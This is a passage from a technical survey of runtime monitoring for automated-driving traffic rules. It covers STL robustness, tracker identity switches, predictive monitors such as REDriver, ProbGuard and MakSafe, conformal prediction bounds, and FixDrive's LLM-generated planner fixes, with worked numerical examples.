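Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) add arithmetic in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*. In their example, a software agent must always hold the cheapest concert ticket offered so far, and the requirement is that it ends up with one particular ticket, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent finds a ticket for 95 euros, the monitor can conclude that the requirement will fail, whatever happens later. SceneFlow's automata can recognise a violation as inevitable only from the order of true and false propositions, not by comparing prices or distances. With even simple arithmetic, the general problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. They therefore identify restricted classes of formulas that a program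 can handle. They also assume that facts about known objects, such as a ticket's price, never change, which suits the layout of lanes better than the position of a hidden car.

In *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues at Toyota (2026) extended an existing pattern language so that it could require the same object to appear in successive images. The pattern [car][car] matches two consecutive images that each contain a car, but not necessarily the same one. The earlier version of the language could not express "the same pedestrian is present for five frames". To make this possible, the researchers introduced a quantified variable, which meant redeveloping the language's semantics and matching algorithms.

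Spatial logics describe where things are in relation to each other. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide a motorway into a grid and name the vehicles on it. Operators such as "front" and "left" move the point of view by one cell, and another operator stores the current cell under a new name. A formula can then require that the ego vehicle's next position is one cell ahead of its stored position, unless the vehicle in front occupies that cell. This describes following and overtaking compactly, but the stored name refers to a cell, not a vehicle. Users also have to name the vehicles in advance, whereas SceneFlow can bind a variable to any vehicle that appears. Tulcan and colleagues use the logic offline to generate traffic situations that satisfy a formula, for example as test cases, and allow each run up to ten minutes.

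A simpler alternative suits rules that involve only the ego vehicle and one other road user. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) writes each such rule as a formula with two variables, one for the ego vehicle and one for the other road user, and applies it to each other road user in turn. With 20 others nearby, each rule needs 20 checks. This covers much of the ego vehicle's own conduct, but not right of way between two other vehicles. Each check still needs a reliable identity for the other road user.

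### When the tracker loses a vehicle

A car's *tracker* links the detections in successive images and gives each object a number. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of such systems, describes two kinds of identity switch. The tracker either gives an existing number to a different object or gives the same object a second number. Typical causes are unstable detection and objects that look alike, move abruptly or hide one another. According to the review, the problem of keeping identities over long gaps is only partly solved.

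The two kinds of switch cause opposite errors in the tailgating rule. If the tracker transfers the van's number to the car in the next lane, the monitor treats the two as the same vehicle and again produces the false report that SceneFlow was meant to prevent. If the van receives a new number instead, the monitor can miss a real violation. Suppose the limit is 2.5 seconds and the ego vehicle follows the van too closely for 4 seconds. A new number halfway through splits this into two periods of 2 seconds, neither of which exceeds the limit.

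If a car's tracking number changes at a stop sign, the monitor can miss a right-of-way violation. Suppose a blue car arrives before the ego vehicle. While both are waiting, a lorry briefly hides the blue car, which then reappears under a new number. If the monitor has dropped the old number's position, it no longer requires the ego vehicle to wait for the blue car. The formula does not treat the new number as an earlier arrival, because it first appears when the ego vehicle is already at the junction. The ego vehicle can then drive off in front of the blue car without triggering an alarm.

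Ramdhan and colleagues applied a modified version of SceneFlow to their 850 real recordings and measured how often a tracker gave the same object more than one identity number. This happened to 34.1% of the 4,494 tracked objects, although each recording lasted only 15 seconds. On average, an object's best-matching number covered 63.6% of the time it was in view. If these breaks in tracking were independent, both tracks would be intact for only about 43% of pairs of other vehicles.

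Tracking errors help explain why the program often found the right moment but the wrong vehicle. Requiring it to identify the right vehicle lowered the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.55 for following within 60 metres, but made no difference for vehicles cutting in. Ramdhan and colleagues often traced missed situations to broken tracks, and false detections to wrong vehicles, especially on streets lined with parked cars. Their figures are probably worse than a production car would achieve, because they used a single camera and a detector not trained specifically for driving. The detector sometimes identified a pickup twice, once as a car and once as a truck.

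An unstable class can be as harmful as an unstable number. In the fatal Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, several sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* proposes requiring that a new object receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In one sequence from the well-known KITTI dataset, a detector changed a cyclist's class to pedestrian after two images. A monitor for this requirement could warn that verdicts about the object are unreliable, but it also needs stable numbers, because it would treat an object with a new number as a new object.

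The usual measures of tracking quality do not show how well a monitor would work. *Globally Consistent Multi-People Tracking using Motion Patterns* (2016) notes that the most common score penalises an identity switch only at the moment it happens. It prefers a score that counts the whole time a person is tracked under the wrong identity. *FC-Track* (2026) also measures how long switches last. Its tracker made 308 switches, as many as other trackers or slightly more, but most were short.

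Short switches are better for most purposes, but a single wrong scene can end a copy in SceneFlow. If the van has the wrong number in one scene, the monitor starts timing the tailgating again from zero. A formula could tolerate this by requiring the ego vehicle to be too close in, say, four out of five scenes. This would bridge short switches but cause more false alarms when the ego vehicle really has dropped back for a moment. It would not help when a blue car is hidden behind a lorry for several seconds and has a new number when it reappears.

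## Measuring and predicting how close a plan is to a violation

Even a monitor that tracks every road user correctly can report a violation too late. A monitor that observes only the actual drive cannot return "false" for the red-light formula until the 3-second deadline has passed. By then, a car moving at 10 m/s has travelled 30 metres and is probably across the junction.

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that generates monitors from STL formulas and calculates this waiting time from the time limits in the formula. Nested limits add up, so "within 3 seconds the car stops and then stays stopped for 5 seconds" can take 8 seconds to decide. The library then rewrites the formula so that it refers only to the past. For example, a red-light rule becomes "if the light was red and the line was close 3 seconds ago, the speed must have been below 0.5 m/s at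 some point since." The monitor can evaluate this version in every scene, but the result applies to the situation 3 seconds earlier.

A monitor can warn earlier by measuring the margin left before a violation, instead of returning only true or false, and by evaluating the formula on a prediction of the next few seconds.

### How robustness works

The robustness of an STL formula is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. Its size is the margin. The monitor computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

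| Formula | Robustness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x < c | c − x | Speed 85 km/h, limit 90: 5 |
| x > c | x − c | Gap 40 m, minimum 33: 7 |
| not A | minus the value of A | A is 5: −5 |
| A and B | the smaller value | 5 and 7: 5 |
| A or B | the larger value | 5 and 7: 7 |
| always A | the smallest value in any scene | 5, 2, 4: 2 |
| eventually A, within an interval | the largest value in the interval | −3, −1, 2: 2 |

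"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of minus A and B.

For "A until B", the monitor takes each scene in which B might become true and finds the smallest of B's value in that scene and A's values up to then. The robustness is the largest of these results. Suppose a car must keep a gap of more than 2 metres until its speed falls below 0.5 m/s. Over three scenes the gap is 6, 4 and 3 metres, and the speed is 3, 1 and 0.2 m/s. The results are −2.5, −0.5 and 0.3, so the robustness is 0.3.

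Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, connected RTAMT to the simulator and monitored an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They measured robustness as the actual distance minus the minimum distance from the RSS formula. They tried two controller settings, and with both the car came too close to the one ahead at the same traffic light. A true-or-false monitor would have rejected both settings. The robustness values showed that with one setting the car fell only slightly short of the minimum distance and soon recovered, while with the other it fell far short and stayed too close for more than 300 time steps, or 15 seconds. The simulator paused while RTAMT calculated, so the experiment does not show whether the monitor could run in real time on a moving car.

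### The red-light trace in numbers

Sun and colleagues compute robustness for the planned trajectory from the first section. The last column gives the robustness of the plan up to that second:

| Second | Light | Distance to stop line (m) | 2 m minus distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | 44 | −42 | 42 |
| 2 | yellow | 30.66 | −28.66 | 28.66 |
| 4 | yellow | 19.17 | −17.17 | 17.17 |
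| 6 | yellow | 8.15 | −6.15 | 6.15 |
| 8 | red | −0.75 | 2.75 | 0 |

Up to second 6, the condition "the light is red and the line is less than 2 metres ahead" is false. Because its two parts are joined by "and", the condition takes the lower of their values, which is the distance's, and "if … then" reverses the sign. The speed does not affect the result, because the car never slows to 0.5 m/s, so the "then" part is negative throughout.

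At second 8 the car is past the line and the light is red. REDriver scores an equality such as "colour = red" as minus the difference between the two sides, so a true equality scores 0, the highest possible score. This 0 is now the lowest value in the condition. The "then" part is 0.5 − 3.89 = −3.39, and the larger of 0 and −3.39 is 0. REDriver counts any value of 0 or less as a violation, so it treats the obligation to slow down as unmet, although a strict monitor would still return a question mark. This is a sensible precaution for a plan, which the monitor can still change.

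REDriver acts when robustness falls below a threshold set above 0, which allows for errors in the prediction. In the example, the threshold is 10, and the plan's robustness first falls below it at second 6, two seconds before the point beyond the line.

The calculation also shows two weaknesses in the score. First, the score does not show how serious this violation is, because a car that crossed the same line on red at 20 m/s would also score 0. Second, it can be low even when the car is driving lawfully. The example's trace codes green as 1, yellow as 0 and red as 2, which makes green closer to red than yellow is. If the light stayed green, the plan would score 1 at second 8, although crossing would be legal. With a threshold of 10, any car approaching a green light would fall below the threshold 12 metres before the line.

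### Metres, speeds and colours in one minimum

A monitor that joins several rules with "and" takes the smallest of their values, whatever the units. Suppose a car has a margin of 3 metres on the red-light rule and is driving 5 km/h below the speed limit. The minimum is 3, so the red-light rule appears more urgent. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the speed margin is 1.4 and the speed limit appears more urgent. True-or-false values such as "the fog lights are on" have no natural margin.

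*ProbGuard* criticises REDriver for this mixture because no single threshold suits every variable. Dividing each margin by a typical range removes the units, but someone still has to choose the range. With ranges of 50 metres and 90 km/h, the two margins above become 0.06 and 0.056, which are nearly equal. With a range of 100 metres instead of 50, the red-light margin falls to 0.03 and becomes the smaller one.

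Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a variant called *output robustness*, which holds fixed the inputs a system receives and measures only how far the outputs it controls would have to change. In the red-light trace, the colour of the light is an input. If the intended direction also counts as fixed, the output robustness at second 8 is −2.75, because the car would have to be 2.75 metres further back to no longer meet the condition. On green, the value is infinite, since nothing the car does at that moment can break the rule. This removes both weaknesses of the original number. However, the value is also infinite on yellow, so it drops straight from infinity to −2.75, with no intermediate values that could serve as an early warning.

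Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replace distances with probabilities. For a proposition such as "the ego vehicle is in the same lane as vehicle 7", a program generates many trajectories that the ego vehicle could drive from its current state. It combines them with predicted or recorded movements of the other vehicles and counts how often the proposition keeps its present truth value. The average over the prediction period is P, and the robustness of a true proposition is:

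> (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

P<sub>min</sub> and P<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest values of P for that proposition, for example in a dataset. A false proposition has the same expression with a minus sign, so all values lie between −1 and 1. If the proposition is true now and remains true in 100%, 90% and 50% of the trajectories over three time steps, P is 0.8. With a P<sub>min</sub> of 0.4 and a P<sub>max</sub> of 1, the robustness is 0.67.

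Generating all these trajectories during a drive takes too long, so Lin and colleagues trained a regression model to estimate the result from the current scene. They correct the model's output whenever its sign contradicts the true-or-false value. In tests with recorded traffic, their measure was more precise than traditional measures, and a planner that used it obeyed traffic rules by a wider margin than the human drivers in the recordings.

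This is a better basis for comparing rules than raw units, but a value of 0.5 still does not mean the same probability for every proposition, because each has its own extremes. The result also depends on which trajectories the program includes. If many are manoeuvres that the car's planner would never choose, a stable situation will look fragile.

### Bounds for an unfinished drive

During a drive, the trace is incomplete, so the monitor cannot compute an exact robustness for the whole trip. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) introduces an algorithm that instead returns an interval from the worst to the best robustness that any continuation could produce.

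If the speed limit is 90 km/h and a car that can reach 180 has so far reached at most 85, its final robustness will be between −90 and 5. If the car then reaches 93, the upper bound falls to −3 and the verdict is permanently "false". *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the same kind of bounds alongside the verdicts true, false and unknown.

These intervals are correct whatever happens next, but they are usually too wide to justify a warning because they include unlikely continuations, such as the driver accelerating fully for no reason. Reachable sets narrow the intervals by excluding physically impossible movements. To warn only of likely violations, a monitor needs a prediction of what will happen next.

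### Checking a plan against one predicted future

REDriver checks the car's plan against a single prediction of the surrounding traffic. In the red-light example, that prediction has one car changing lanes, another standing still, and a pedestrian staying in the same place for eight seconds.

The result is only as accurate as this single predicted future. If the light were still yellow at second 8, the same plan would score 2 instead of 0 and would not count as a violation. The verdict therefore depends on predicting when the light will change to within about two seconds. The threshold gives some protection against such errors, but how much depends on the situation. A threshold of 10 metres might cover nearly all errors on a quiet road but very few at a crowded junction.

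### Branching forecasts

A car that has not yet chosen a lane has more than one plausible plan, and a rule may allow one and forbid another. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of forecasts. The root is the current scene, and each branch follows a different action by the ego vehicle. A program evaluates the rule on each branch separately.

Their case study uses a rule on *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would touch if they continued as forecast. It must be more than 2 seconds. The ego vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s and is about to reach the end of its lane, which divides into two:

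| Choice | Vehicle ahead | Speed of that vehicle | Gap | Time to collision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | V2 | 5 m/s | 5.5 m | none, the gap stays constant | safe |
| Right lane | V3 | 2 m/s | 5.5 m | 1.8 s | violation |

Both vehicles ahead are equally far away, and the scene is the same. A single verdict for the scene would be wrong for one of the lanes. The tree also lets a planner find which action leads to the violation. If the ego vehicle slows to 2 m/s, it no longer reaches the fork within 2 seconds, and MakSafe reports no violation.

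MakSafe evaluates the rule only when something relevant happens, such as entering a lane, rather than at regular time steps, which makes it very fast. With 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles, one check took at most about 23 to 61 microseconds. However, the ego vehicle in the speed test never reached a fork within the forecast period, so the test did not measure how much longer a check takes when the tree has many branches for the ego vehicle. Four possible actions at each of five successive decisions would give 4⁵ = 1,024 branches.

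The tree branches only on the ego vehicle's actions. The forecast assumes that every other vehicle keeps its acceleration constant, so if V2 brakes suddenly after the ego vehicle has chosen the left lane, the "safe" verdict was wrong. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast. MakSafe also gives no probabilities, so it cannot represent that V2 is much more likely to brake when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

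### Learning the probabilities from earlier drives

ProbGuard estimates the probability that the car will never violate a rule. It first reduces each scene to a few true-or-false propositions from the rule, such as "the light is yellow" and "the car is moving". Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded drives to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It then combines the chain with the countdown automaton for the rule's time limit to compute the probability of no violation, and raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

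Suppose that after the light turns yellow, 60% of the recorded cars begin to stop and 40% keep going. Half of those that keep going stop just in time, and the other half break the rule. The probability of staying legal is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is above the threshold θ = 0.7, so there is no alarm. If the car keeps going, the probability falls to 0.5 and the alarm goes off.

The researchers tested ProbGuard with Apollo in seven simulated scenarios that end in violations, and compared it with REDriver. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms. At θ = 0.3 there were none, at 0.5 the rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%. These are the average warning times in seconds:

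| Requirement | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Stop for a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| No collision (left turn) | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| No collision (other scenario) | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
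| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it is weak evidence that the monitor can predict violations. A monitor that sounded continuously would give even longer warnings. The useful results are in the θ = 0.3 column, where four of the seven warnings leave enough time for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop by braking at 4 m/s², which takes about 3.5 seconds. The other three come less than a second before the violation.

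At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios and later in three, with two ties. The comparison is hard to interpret because *ProbGuard* reports no false-alarm rate for REDriver. REDriver gave no advance warning in the yellow-light scenario or the first two red-light scenarios at its lower thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8.

The probabilities are based on little data. The researchers recorded 30 drives per scenario, but by their own analysis they needed 185 to 1,016 to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the left-turn scenario, the model's estimated collision risk for a slow car was 47.15% without a priority vehicle ahead and 56.78% with one. A higher risk with a priority vehicle is plausible, but with 30 drives the difference could easily be due to chance. Each model also covers only one scenario. A car on the road would need a model that covers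 situations nobody has labelled in advance, or a reliable way to choose among many models.

A Markov chain also has no memory beyond its current state. If the state records only that the light is yellow and the car is moving, a car that has been braking hard for a second gets the same risk estimate as one that is accelerating. Adding propositions would separate the two cases, but it would also multiply the number of states and require more drives. The monitor took about 0.1 seconds per check, which the researchers consider acceptable if it runs once or twice per second.

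*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) defines two standards for a monitor's estimates of the probability of staying safe. Estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of staying safe do stay safe, and *conservative* if at least 70% do. The paper's monitor, which was tested on simulated water tanks, looks up probabilities computed in advance from a deliberately pessimistic model.

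A car can be in real danger for a moment and still avoid a violation, so ProbGuard's false alarms do not prove that its estimates are badly calibrated. To test calibration, researchers would have to group similar estimates from many drives, safe and unsafe, and compare the predicted risk in each group with how often violations followed. A planner that weighs a 30% risk of a violation against a delay needs that evidence.

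### A bound from past prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* provides a guarantee without a model of how traffic behaves. It uses only a record of how wrong earlier predictions were. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it directly to robustness. They set aside K *calibration* drives that the predictor has not learned from. For each one, they compute the robustness that the predictor expected and the robustness that the drive actually had:

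> R<sub>i</sub> = predicted robustness − actual robustness, for drive i
>
> C = the p-th smallest of R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>K</sub>, where p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

A positive R<sub>i</sub> means that the prediction was too optimistic. The permitted failure probability is δ, and for a new drive the guarantee is:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C

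Suppose nine calibration drives gave these errors in metres, in order of size:

> −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 2.6

With δ = 0.2, p is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 1.4. If the predicted margin is now 3 metres, the actual margin will be at least 1.6 metres with at least 80% probability. If the predicted margin is 1 metre, the lower bound is −0.4 metres, so the monitor cannot rule out a violation at this confidence level and should raise an alarm.

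If the new drive comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so the chance that it is among the eight smallest is 8 in 10. This guarantee holds for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can inspect, but a bad predictor makes large errors, which lead to a large C and many unnecessary alarms.

Higher confidence requires more drives. With δ = 0.1, p is 9 and C rises to 2.6. With δ = 0.05, p would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite bound exists. A finite bound requires at least 19 drives for 95% confidence and at least 999 for 99.9%.

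Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on two learned lane-keeping controllers in a long left turn. For each controller they used 700 drives to train the predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One requirement was to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first 10 seconds. The other was to recover from any deviation above 1.25 metres within 5 seconds and then stay below that for another 5. The target was 95%:

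| Controller | Test drives within the bound: stay in lane | Test drives within the bound: recover |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a driver | 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Trained with a safety function | 95 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The count of 92 is compatible with a true rate of 95%, since chance alone moves such a count by two or three drives. Both requirements concern the ego vehicle's position in its lane, which is comparatively easy to predict. A right-of-way requirement would be a harder test, because the actual robustness depends on what other drivers decide.

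The method can also put a bound on each predicted position and compute the worst-case robustness from those bounds. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, and therefore what the planner needs to change, but it is more conservative and needs far more data. In a test with a simulated F-16, the formula covered 200 time steps, and the researchers had to divide the 5% failure probability among them. This required at least 3,999 calibration flights, and they had 5,680. They had only 200 drives for each of the CARLA controllers, so they did not try this approach on them.

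### What a 95% guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all drives. Suppose 90% of drives take place on dry roads and 10% in rain. If the bound holds in 99% of the dry drives and only 60% of the wet ones, it still holds in 95% of drives overall. An engineer who wants 95% in rain has to calibrate separately on wet drives, and needs enough of them to do so.

The guarantee also applies to only one check at one chosen moment, whereas a monitor repeats the check several times per second. If 20 checks were independent, the chance that all 20 bounds hold would be only 36%. Successive checks are closely related, so the real figure is probably much higher, but the basic theorem doesn't provide it. One remedy is to lower the failure probability of each check to 0.25%, which again requires more calibration drives.

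Some rules are also hard to bound because their robustness can change abruptly. With output robustness, a wrong prediction about a traffic light can give a predicted robustness of infinity when the actual value is −2.75, so the error is infinite. If this happens in more than a share δ of the calibration drives, C is infinite too. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to rules about distance and speed than to rules that depend on a signal changing.

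*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses situations with several distinct possible outcomes. These are common at junctions, where an oncoming car may turn or go straight, and a single bound that covers both possibilities may be too wide to be useful.

### When the road differs from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the new drive comes from the same source as the calibration drives. This can fail when the car moves from a simulator to a real road or to a new city with different drivers, or when a planner update changes how the car behaves. The monitor can also break the assumption if it corrects plans now but did not during the calibration drives, because the car will then get into situations that are rare in the calibration data.

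Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the guarantee to a limited amount of change. One measure they use is the *total variation distance* ε. If ε is 0.1, no event is more than 10 percentage points more or less likely on the road than in the calibration data. For this measure, the correction amounts to a different choice from the list of errors:

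> p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

In the example with nine drives and δ = 0.2, an ε of 0.1 raises p from 8 to 9 and C from 1.4 to 2.6 metres. With ε = 0.2, p is 10 and there is no finite bound. Once ε is as large as δ, no number of calibration drives gives a finite bound.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude of a simulated F-16. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration flights and 3.5 feet to the test flights, and aimed for 80% coverage. With an ε of 0.142, the bound came from the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 errors instead of the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions, the corrected method reached the target and the ordinary method did not. The more cautious method, which bounds individual predictions, reached 80% even without the correction.

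The change in noise was small, but it would have ruled out a 95% guarantee, because the shift of 0.142 exceeds the 0.05 failure probability that such a guarantee allows. A traffic-law monitor should miss far fewer than one violation in twenty, so the permitted shift is tiny. The guarantee also requires knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from samples of both kinds of flight, but a company entering a new city has no recordings from there yet.

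If some recordings from the new setting exist, engineers can give more weight to the calibration drives that resemble it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, do this for a related task, learning STL formulas from data. They estimate how much more common each kind of trajectory is in the new setting than in the old one, and weight its errors by that ratio. If rain accounts for 10% of the calibration drives and 40% of the new ones, each wet drive gets a weight of four and each dry drive a weight of two thirds. This can give a much tighter bound than planning for the worst shift of a given size, but the weights are estimated from limited data. Weighting also cannot make up for conditions missing from the calibration drives, such as snow, because there are no errors from those conditions to weight.

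## Correcting a plan instead of braking

When a monitor predicts a violation, the car still has to do something about it. Braking, the usual response to an obstacle, fails to correct many breaches of traffic law:

| Violation | Effect of emergency braking | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a green light although the junction is clear | The car keeps waiting | Move off |
| Stopping inside a junction | The car stays in the way of crossing traffic | Drive on and clear the junction |
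| Changing lanes without signalling | The indicator stays off | Switch on the indicator |
| Standing behind an obstacle in the fast lane | The car stays where it is | Move to the free lane on the right |
| Driving faster than 30 km/h in fog | The car stops where others may not see it | Slow to 30 km/h |

The right correction differs from row to row. Engineers could program one response for each rule, but REDriver derives the response from the formula.

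### From a low score to a changed plan

Sun and colleagues want a large gain in robustness, the margin before a violation, for a small change to the plan. They write this as a fraction to maximise:

> (robustness after − robustness before) / (change to the trajectory + change to the commands)

REDriver doesn't search all possible trajectories for the best value. It takes a shortcut:

1. Find the earliest step at which the plan's robustness falls below the threshold.
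2. Replace every minimum and maximum in the robustness calculation with a smooth approximation.
3. Compute a gradient for each variable at that step, which is the change in robustness per unit of change in the variable.
4. Change the controllable variable with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign, and pass the plan to the control module.
5. Check the resulting commands, and correct any that break a rule.

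The smoothing is necessary because an ordinary minimum depends only on the smallest value, and its slope jumps when another value becomes the smallest. The smooth maximum is:

> (1/a) × ln(e<sup>ax₁</sup> + … + e<sup>axₘ</sup>), with a = 10

The smooth minimum is the same expression with the signs of the inputs and the result reversed. Suppose a rule requires a speed above 5 m/s, and the planned speeds leave margins of 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09. The ordinary minimum is 0.09, and the smooth minimum is 0.087. The last speed gets a gradient of 0.97, and nearly all of the remaining 0.03 goes to the speed before it.

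REDriver can alter the planned speed, acceleration, direction, lane and position. It can't alter every variable that has a gradient, such as the colour of a traffic light. To choose a new position, it searches for nearby coordinates on the road. This search doesn't check separately for collisions, so the specification must include a collision rule.

### The red-light plan, repaired

In the red-light example, the plan's robustness first falls below the threshold of 10 at second 6, where it is 6.15. The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5. The gradient for speed is less than one ten-millionth, because the distances determine the score at this point. REDriver therefore changes the position:

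> (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres

REDriver moves the waypoint for second 6 back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres. Robustness up to that second rises to 13.85, which is more than REDriver was aiming for. The stop line and the junction are equally far away in this example, so the smooth maximum splits a gradient of 1 between them. Moving the car changes both distances at once, so moving the waypoint back 3.85 metres would have been enough. Sun and colleagues deliberately ignore such links between variables because modelling them would amount to rebuilding the planner.

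A large step can also lower robustness. If a rule requires a speed between 10 and 100 and the car is travelling at 8, robustness is −2. Raising the speed to 103 would lower robustness to −3. REDriver halves the step until robustness no longer falls. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough change always increases the smoothed score, but not that the repaired plan obeys the rule or that a car could drive it.

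The example fails on both counts:

| Second | Original position (m) | Average speed since last waypoint (m/s) | Repaired position (m) | Average speed since last waypoint (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.83 | 5.7 | 24.83 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 5.5 | 28.15 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 44.75 | 4.5 | 44.75 | 8.3 |

The repaired plan keeps the original waypoint speeds of 5.44 m/s at second 4 and 5.09 m/s at second 6. To match both speeds and cover only 3.32 metres in between, the car would have to brake to a stop and accelerate again, both at more than 8 m/s². It would then have to average 8.3 m/s to reach a waypoint 0.75 metres past the stop line, so the repaired plan, taken literally, still runs the red light.

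The method can work anyway because the car never drives the whole plan. The published counts imply that Apollo replaced its plan roughly 7 to 12 times per second, so changing a waypoint six seconds ahead probably has little effect. Once the low score lies in the part that the car is about to drive, moving a waypoint back makes the control module slow the car, and the next plan starts from that lower speed. This requires a control module that neither rejects inconsistent waypoints nor tries to hit them exactly. The changes in the experiments were also smaller than those in the example, with thresholds between 0 and 1.2 and an average shift of less than a metre.

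### Results on Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on three simulated junctions where Apollo 7.0 often broke the Chinese rules on traffic lights. They ran each threshold 100 times. These are the runs without a violation:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 (at 0.7 and 0.9) | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 (at 0.9) | 35 |
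| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 (at 0.6) | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo failed because it hesitated at a green light. REDriver made it drive on, which an emergency brake could not have done, and the average time to get through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds.

The gain at the T-junction may be due to chance. Random variation alone moves the difference between two such counts by about 7, and 55 is the best result from 13 thresholds, five of which did worse than Apollo alone. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo's stop command sometimes overrode the repaired trajectory, which limits REDriver in dense traffic.

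The sharp drop at a threshold of 1.0 occurs because many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so REDriver starts to "repair" them. At the single-direction junction, it altered 3.6% of the plans at a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6% at 1.0. Sun and colleagues found the useful range by first running Apollo several times in each scenario, but a car on an unfamiliar road has no such trial runs.

The check itself is fast. It took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

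A broader test covered 14 rules and sub-rules, and counted a rule as enforced if more than half of the runs passed. REDriver enforced seven. The other seven failed because the simulator lacked the necessary features. Four of these concern indicators, warning lights or other signals. In fog, for example, REDriver tries the possible settings, finds that the fog lights and hazard lights must be on, and sends the commands, but the simulated car has no fog lights. The final command check therefore remains largely untested on the rules that depend on it most, including the rule against omitting a signal.

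REDriver assumes that sensor data is accurate, which is especially risky when a rule can make a waiting car move off. Apollo's stop command protects against an imminent crash, but not against a misread traffic light.

### Decisions that a moved waypoint cannot reverse

The same group later tested REDriver on eight scenarios with the newer Apollo 9.0. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, compared it with a method that changes the planner's settings between drives:

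| What Apollo does wrong | Apollo passes | REDriver passes | FixDrive suggestions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to yield to traffic going straight | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turns left at a stop sign without yielding | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters the junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters the junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
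| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaches a junction with a traffic jam | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

REDriver did well when changing the speed or position was enough, but it never prevented the two failures to yield. In the first, Apollo had predicted that the other vehicle would not be in its way and had decided not to yield. REDriver used the same prediction and could not reverse the decision.

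FixDrive analyses the record of a drive that went wrong, using robustness to find the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss. It sends pictures of both, with a short description, to GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a small program in a language called μDrive. One rule it wrote for the first scenario increased the following, yielding and overtaking distances whenever a vehicle was less than 10 metres ahead. The analysis took less than 15 minutes, and each query cost about $0.08.

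For every scenario, at least some of the 20 suggestions worked, and the best ones then passed every run. The comparison with REDriver is unfair because REDriver had to respond during the drive, while FixDrive had a recording of the same scenario and a simulator in which to discard suggestions that failed. A better test is whether the programs cause harm in other scenarios. Sun and colleagues applied all 22 programs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car completed 253 and had eight accidents, compared with 244 and nine for the unmodified Apollo.

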